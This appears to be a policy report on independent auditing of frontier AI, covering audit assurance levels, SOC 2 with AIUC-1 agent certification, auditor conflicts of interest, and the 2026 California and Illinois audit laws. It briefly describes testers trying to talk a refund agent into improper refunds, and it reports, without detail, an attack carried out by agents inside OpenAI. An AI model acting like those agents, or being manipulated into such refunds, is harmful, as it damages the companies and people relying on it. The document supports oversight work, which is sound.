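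Suppose a developer says that every copy of its model runs behind a filter for questions about biological weapons. At the lowest level, an auditor might test one product's filter and accept the company's list of products. An AAL-2 auditor might compare the list with internal records and interview the engineers. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would need to show that the company was not secretly running an unfiltered copy, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably for a company with many data centres.

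The levels also make an audit report harder to misread. A customer who sees "AAL-1" knows that the auditor took much of the company's information on trust, while the word "audited" alone might suggest a much more thorough check. Accountants have struggled for decades with this kind of misunderstanding, which they call the expectations gap. The public thinks a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors mean something more modest by it.

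Much of the paper's proposal comes from financial auditing. Private firms would examine a company's confidential information, check specific claims and internal controls, and publish conclusions that outsiders could use. They would treat honest error and deliberate deception as different problems. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms, would supervise them. It could revoke a firm's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. The paper recommends private auditors over government ones because governments find it hard to hire enough specialists and because government auditing could concentrate power over AI in one institution.

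It also argues that copying accountants would not be enough. Enron and Wirecard collapsed after auditors had approved their accounts, and the paper links such failures to auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Following the correct procedure can also distract auditors from a serious problem that no procedure covers. The paper therefore borrows from penetration testing, in which security specialists try to break into a client's systems by combining small weaknesses that an auditor with a checklist would examine separately.

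The other difficulty is that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, whereas a financial audit covers a fixed past period. The paper recommends that findings state the assumptions they depend on and expire automatically when one of them no longer holds. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, carry out extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically.

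The work could be divided according to that schedule, although the paper does not assign it this way. A company's board and reporting lines change slowly enough that an accounting firm could review them once a year. Specialist evaluators could do the reviews that follow a new model. If both used the same record of which model was running where, that information would only have to be collected once.

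The paper recommends a new accreditation programme run by the evaluation field, with certificates for different levels and specialities. An existing accreditation body such as ANAB could perhaps run it instead, borrowing specialist evaluators to examine applicants. This would avoid building a second accreditation system, but it would work only if the accreditor let the specialists decide what counts as technical competence.

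### The AICPA and AIUC combination

Two organisations have begun to sell a combination of the older and newer methods for AI agents. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, owns SOC 2, a common examination of companies that handle other companies' data. AIUC, a start-up that works on insurance for AI agents, developed a standard called AIUC-1. Desai describes a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and repeats the technical tests every quarter.

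Licensed accounting firms carry out SOC 2 examinations. Every examination covers security, and the client can add availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the firm assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, it also assesses whether they worked over a period, often between three months and a year. The firm interviews staff, inspects records and checks samples, for instance by picking 25 former employees and confirming that each lost access to the company's systems on time.

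AIUC-1 covers the agent itself, in the areas of data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Technical testers also try to make the agent misbehave. For a customer service agent that can issue refunds, the accountant would check who can change its instructions and whether the company logs those changes. The testers would pose as customers and try to talk the agent into refunding something they never bought. If researchers published a new trick in May, the next quarterly test could include it, whereas an annual examination might not include it until the following year.

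This division of labour is sensible and should save some duplication, because the evidence about passwords, logs and staff access can serve both parts. A quarterly schedule gives each agent four technical tests a year, though the agent can still change between tests.

The combination only partly covers catastrophic risks. AIUC-1's part on society includes safeguards against serious misuse, such as cyberattacks, and a tester could find that an agent gives dangerous answers it should refuse. But the certificate is for agents that businesses buy and use. The Hugging Face attack came from agents inside OpenAI that no customer had bought, so no product certificate would have covered them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Axios that releasing a model is "no longer the important barrier for harm". He and some other evaluators want outsiders to test models during training.

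A SOC 2 examination also provides little evidence about whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Measuring this can require a trial with human participants, which would be slow and expensive to repeat every quarter. A version of the scheme for frontier AI might repeat automated tests quarterly and run the human trial only when their results changed noticeably.

Insurance could make such a scheme stricter, because an insurer loses money if it relies on a lenient certificate. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites AIUC's standard as an example of how insurers might offer better terms to companies with audited systems. But the incentive is weakest for the largest disasters, because an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million loses the same amount whether an attack costs $50 million or $10 billion.

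### Who pays the auditor

A company that pays for its own audit can usually choose the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Bond ratings had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the mortgage securities they were selling, and could take their business to whichever agency was most generous. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies also relied on poor models of house prices, so the conflict of interest explains only part of the failure. AI evaluators' methods are similarly imperfect, and an auditor can more easily favor a client when test results are open to interpretation.

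The AI audit market has unusually few clients. Six companies signed the accord, and an audit firm that offends one of them could lose a sixth of the signatories' business or more. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in comments to CNBC whether an auditor would stop getting work after an unfavourable report. Large accounting firms have thousands of other clients and could better afford to lose one AI company. But unlike a small non-profit, they might also hope to sell that company tax advice or consulting.

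Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now, and its $1 billion works out at $200 million or more a year, nearly three times the commitments METR raised in six months. Accenture also helps businesses adopt Claude under a partnership the two companies announced in December 2025. On a plain reading, this partnership breaks the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and said that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight.

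METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, which removes the most direct conflict of interest. But METR still needs OpenAI's permission to investigate again, and a developer can punish an evaluator for unwelcome findings by cutting off access as easily as by cutting off fees. Donations can create a conflict too, because a non-profit that depends on a few people who worry about AI catastrophe may find it easier to raise money after an alarming report than after a reassuring one.

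An experiment with pollution auditors gives some evidence that changing who pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. In Gujarat, India, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial of a different system at randomly selected factories. A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned them at random, and other technicians repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

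The experiment changed several things at once, so payment alone may not explain the results. Remeasuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than repeating a judgement about whether a model is dangerous. Even so, most of the design would work for AI audits. If each of the six signatories paid $20 million a year into a fund, an independent board could use the $120 million to assign an accounting firm and a specialist evaluator to each company. The board could also pay a different evaluator to repeat a sample of the tests. This would duplicate some work, but it would let customers and regulators find out how often auditors miss problems. The fund could not guarantee auditors access, so the companies would have to promise it in a contract or a law would have to require it.

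## How lawmakers have divided the work

California and Illinois both passed laws on independent AI checks in 2026, but made nearly opposite choices. California will decide which organisations are qualified to check advanced AI, but does not require developers to hire them. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year, and lets them choose which one. Neither scheme has started, so the laws are evidence of what legislators wanted and what their critics feared, but not yet of whether either approach works.

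### How SB 813 changed

California's SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records. Its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with an AI bill a month later. The legislature amended it eight times in all before Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Successive versions, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), moved the job of writing safety standards from private groups to the state and then most of the way back.

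| Version | Who would write the standards | What the state would do | Legal effect of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private regulatory organisations | The Attorney General approves the organisations | A defence against liability |
| May 2025 | Private regulatory organisations | The Attorney General also sets minimum requirements for them | A presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
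| January 2026 | Independent verification organisations (IVOs) | A new commission designates IVOs and compares their standards | None |
| June 2026 | The commission, in two tiers | The commission also sets criteria for IVOs | None at first; a later amendment made an audit relevant evidence |
| August 2026, enacted | IVOs propose their own methods | A state agency designates IVOs | An audit is relevant evidence, but not conclusive |

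In the 2025 versions, a private organisation would have sent the Attorney General a plan for assessing models and reducing risks such as cyberattacks and help with weapons. The Attorney General could accept or reject the plan but not modify it. An approved organisation could then certify models for three years.

The certificate was valuable because it would have helped developers in court. Suppose an AI system running warehouse machinery injured a worker, who sued the developer. Under the May 2025 text, a developer with a current certificate would start with a presumption in its favour, and the worker would have to produce evidence that the developer had been careless. Harmonised standards give companies a similar advantage in the EU, but only after national bodies have approved the text and the Commission has reviewed it. In California, a private organisation could have both written the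 standard and awarded the certificate, which would have given developers a reason to look for the most lenient organisation.

The Senate's appropriations committee blocked this version in May 2025. In its analysis, the committee warned that the presumption might encourage more lawsuits and make them more complex, at an unknown cost to the courts. McNerney amended the bill in January 2026 to remove the presumption, and the committee passed it that month. The presumption was probably one obstacle, but the amendments also meant the Attorney General, whose department had expected extra costs, would no longer designate organisations.

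By June the new commission was to write the standards itself. The standards would have two tiers, one for the minimum needed to comply with state law and one for systems that went well beyond it. Independent experts could submit standards for the advanced tier, a form of staged transfer to a state body instead of ISO. McNerney's announcement, *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification* (EIN Presswire), compared the framework with electrical and mechanical standards and with LEED, a rating system for green buildings.

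The Assembly's appropriations committee estimated that the commission's work would probably cost tens of millions of dollars. On 24 August McNerney removed the commission and both tiers of standards. The Assembly passed the final text 67 to 6 on 30 August, and no senator voted against it.

### What the enacted law asks of the state

The law gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its application requirements and criteria for IVOs. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature. An applicant must describe its staff's qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. Once designated, an IVO must report every year on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence.

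The state has taken on accreditation and left private groups to write and run the tests. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, told ISE Magazine that this approach keeps pace with technology "instead of freezing a single test into law" (*California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*). This is the usual argument for a separate track, and the law mostly follows it.

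The law also requires the agency to align its procedures and criteria, "to the extent practicable", with "existing professional and regulatory audit and assurance standards, frameworks, and criteria". The agency must also try to reduce duplication by accepting reports and audits that companies commissioned for similar requirements. There is little duplication to reduce for now, because SB 813 does not require any developer to undergo an audit. The provision would matter much more if California made audits compulsory.

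The enacted law omits a useful provision from the 2025 text that let the Attorney General revoke an organisation's approval if new technology made its methods obsolete. The law lists six things the agency must consider when it suspends or removes an IVO, including conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity, but not obsolete methods. The agency could probably treat an outdated test as a sign of incompetence, which is on the list, but naming outdated methods explicitly would be safer.

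The last amendments, on 26 August, also changed the rules on IVOs' financial independence. Two days earlier, the bill had defined an IVO as having no financial dependence on the company it assessed. Read strictly, this definition could have excluded any evaluator that earned much of its income from one developer. The enacted law lets IVOs accept payment at "reasonable market rates" as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This allows more evaluators to qualify, but they still face commercial pressure to please their clients.

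Newsom shortened the timetable nine days after signing the law. His executive order requires the agency to publish the IVO requirements and criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months before the legal deadline, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The agency therefore has about seven and a half months from the order. ISO and the IEC took about 33 months to produce their rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, but California's criteria may be much less detailed.

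### The auditor registry

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, became law on the same day as SB 813. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes registration as a mandatory first tier and IVO designation as a voluntary second tier.

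To register, an auditor lists any accreditations it holds, the laws it audits against and a standard operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those from ISO and NIST. It must keep its reports for at least ten years. It may not evaluate its own earlier work, so a firm that helped design a developer's safeguards could not later audit them. It also may not assign someone who was responsible for the same subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

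These rules come largely from ordinary auditing and suit accounting and certification firms well. They barely address whether an auditor can judge a model's abilities, which is the work the IVO tier is meant to do. In a letter supporting SB 813, Anthropic wrote that audits assess a company's internal controls, while IVOs can make technical assessments of the models themselves. California has therefore divided the work between accountants and specialist evaluators, roughly as the audit market has begun to do.

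The definitions do not fully match this division. Both laws define a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts these audits, so a group that only tests whether models can help make weapons might not qualify as an IVO. But under another clause, an IVO need not audit compliance with state law to register, so legislators apparently wanted to include such groups. The agency will have to resolve this conflict before it can say who may apply.

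### The Business Software Alliance's objections

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and the accounting firm EY, wrote to McNerney on 25 August. It welcomed the previous day's removal of the commission and its standards from the bill, and a new statement that the law does not require audits, but it still opposed the bill on five grounds (Business Software Alliance, 2026). The final amendments came the next day.

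| Objection | What the final amendments changed |
|---|---|
| Designating IVOs is premature while assurance methods are still developing | Nothing |
| The bill has too few safeguards for competence | Applicants must submit evidence of their qualifications, but the law sets no minimum experience and requires no accreditation or independently validated methods |
| California should build on international standards and accreditation | The agency must consider existing standards when it sets its criteria, but it need only align with them where practicable |
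| The bill gives undefined "identified standards" weight in lawsuits | Nothing |
| Impact assessments and risk management programmes would be better tools | Nothing |

The amendments did a little to address two of the objections. They may not have been a response to the letter, since legislators could have drafted them earlier. The Senate's final analysis still listed BSA as an opponent.

BSA's concern about acting too early is partly reasonable. It argues that the state should decide which uses of AI need outside verification, and what the verifiers should examine, before deciding who is qualified. Choosing IVOs too early could favour particular methods before anyone knows whether they work. NIST takes a similar view of conformity assessment for AI. But developers are already hiring outside assessors, partly because of the White House accord, so waiting would leave customers with less help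 in telling competent assessors from incompetent ones.

BSA is less convincing when it asks California to rely on existing accreditation, because no established scheme covers tests of dangerous capabilities. If California had required accreditation, certification firms could have qualified well before METR or Apollo Research. The state could still accept existing accreditation as proof of good management and assess technical skill separately. The alignment clause seems to allow this.

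The objection about lawsuits is the most specific. An audit performed to a standard "identified" under the law is relevant evidence in a case about harm from AI, but the law does not specify who identifies a standard or how. BSA feared that companies would buy audits simply to protect themselves in court, making a voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. It wanted the law to state that the lack of an audit cannot by itself prove negligence. The law partly addresses this by providing that failing to follow a standard creates no liability on its own, but a lawyer could still point out that a competitor had paid for an audit and the defendant had not.

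The California Chamber of Commerce had worried more broadly that, under an earlier version of the bill, separate Californian criteria for auditors and tests would fragment international work, raise costs and burden small companies most. Fathom thought that other states might accept California's IVOs, much as professional licences and standards bodies operate across state lines, which would create a national standard without Congress. Either could happen, depending on whether other states recognise California's list or write their own. A bill on independent verification, HB 797, has also come before Virginia legislators.

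Industry was divided. Anthropic supported SB 813, and OpenAI called the two laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement, according to CIO Dive. The listed opponents from outside industry include the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and the trial lawyers' group Consumer Attorneys of California.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois legislators passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, with much less disagreement. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in early July 2026. Its audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

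From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance once a year. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The firm expects few candidates to qualify at first.

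| | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers undergo an audit? | No | Yes, once a year if they are large enough |
| Who may do it? | Registered auditors from 2029; IVO status is optional | An independent third party with demonstrated competence |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer, if it wants one | The developer |
| What does the auditor use? | State law and existing standards for audits; an IVO's own methods for assessing risk | The Act's requirements and generally accepted auditing standards |
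| What does the public see? | Summaries of each IVO's methods | A summary and a redacted copy of each audit report |

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use the first part of that phrase for the rules of financial auditing, which cover matters such as planning, evidence and independence. Those rules give no guidance on how many novices are needed to test whether an AI helps people make biological weapons, or how hard an evaluator should try to break a safeguard.

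TechNet, a technology industry association that also opposed SB 813, has complained that no national standards or certifications exist for this kind of audit. This is largely true of the technical work, and it makes the Illinois requirement harder to apply consistently. However, the Illinois auditor can do much of the required checking without such standards, including checking whether a developer ran the tests it promised in its own framework. The Act lets the developer set the threshold in its framework, so a company with a weak test could still receive a good report.

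The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes, and may require the auditor to work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state. If these copies are detailed enough, they could eventually provide evidence of how often auditors find problems and whether companies fix them, which other industries failed to collect.

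The penalty for a first violation, such as failing to arrange an audit, is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the revenue threshold. Bad publicity, or the penalty of up to $3 million for each later violation, may be a stronger reason to comply.

Overlapping state laws are less of a problem for frontier AI than one might expect. California, New York and Illinois use the same computing and revenue thresholds to define large frontier developers, though New York adds a spending condition. Latham & Watkins thinks that a company already set up to follow California's and New York's rules on safety frameworks, model reports and incidents would need only modest changes for Illinois. The main addition is the audit, which creates demand for qualified auditors. Although the states did not plan it, California's designation offers a way to identify them. A developer could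 probably hire the same group for the Illinois audit and for work in California, and the designation might help show that the group was competent.

### Required audits and voluntary ones

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, has warned that legally required assessments tend to do only the minimum. A developer that must produce an audit report every year has an incentive to hire the cheapest auditor who meets the conditions and to write a framework it can easily follow. A counterargument is that voluntary assessments can be for show, because a company can choose to have its safest product assessed or stop after a bad result.

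Illinois is more exposed to the first problem and California to the second. California's abandoned two-tier standards would have partly addressed both, because a company could have met the legal minimum and then tried to earn a higher rating. Fathom similarly argued that verification by IVOs would give careful companies a market advantage and start a "race to the top". This requires customers to know which verifiers are strict, and IVOs' annual reports on their methods may be too technical to help most customers.

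Miranda Bogen, the Center's chief technologist, viewed California's first step favourably. She told CIO Dive that audits work best with a standard or defined set of expectations, and that she expected more required audits to follow. California already requires audits in one narrower area. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that SB 1119, which Newsom signed the day after SB 813, requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child safety audits.

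### What California may do next

Newsom's September order also asked a group of experts whether the state should go further. The Government Operations Agency prepared the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with four outside experts and dated it 16 November. It recommends requiring developers of advanced models to meet safety standards throughout development. Licensed IVOs would turn those standards into tests, assess models continuously and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026).

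This would bring back the state standards that McNerney removed in August and make them compulsory. It would also be close to the division that Roberts and Ziosi prefer, except that the state would set the general requirements instead of ISO. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state's standards would refer to national and international ones. BSA would therefore get some of the alignment it wanted, but in a much more demanding scheme than the one it opposed.

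The report also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators to developers, which would remove much of the pressure to please a client. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The report also recommends a surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors, to fund public computing. If audits had a fixed minimum and companies could choose how much more to buy, the surcharge would slightly discourage them from buying more.

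None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous models. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations. If each country required its own, developers could face far more duplicate evaluation than American states have caused so far.

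Congress has not yet settled how to divide the work, and the federal Frontier Act has not become law. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the Californian plan, thinks Congress is unlikely to override state rules soon and considers a court challenge the bigger risk (*California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*). Illinois has already prepared for federal rules. Its emergency management agency may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as substantially equivalent to the Illinois Act, and a developer could then follow the federal document instead. Because guidance counts, NIST could in principle write a document that satisfied Illinois law without a vote in Congress or at ISO. NIST's current drafts would not be enough because they cover only particular kinds of test.
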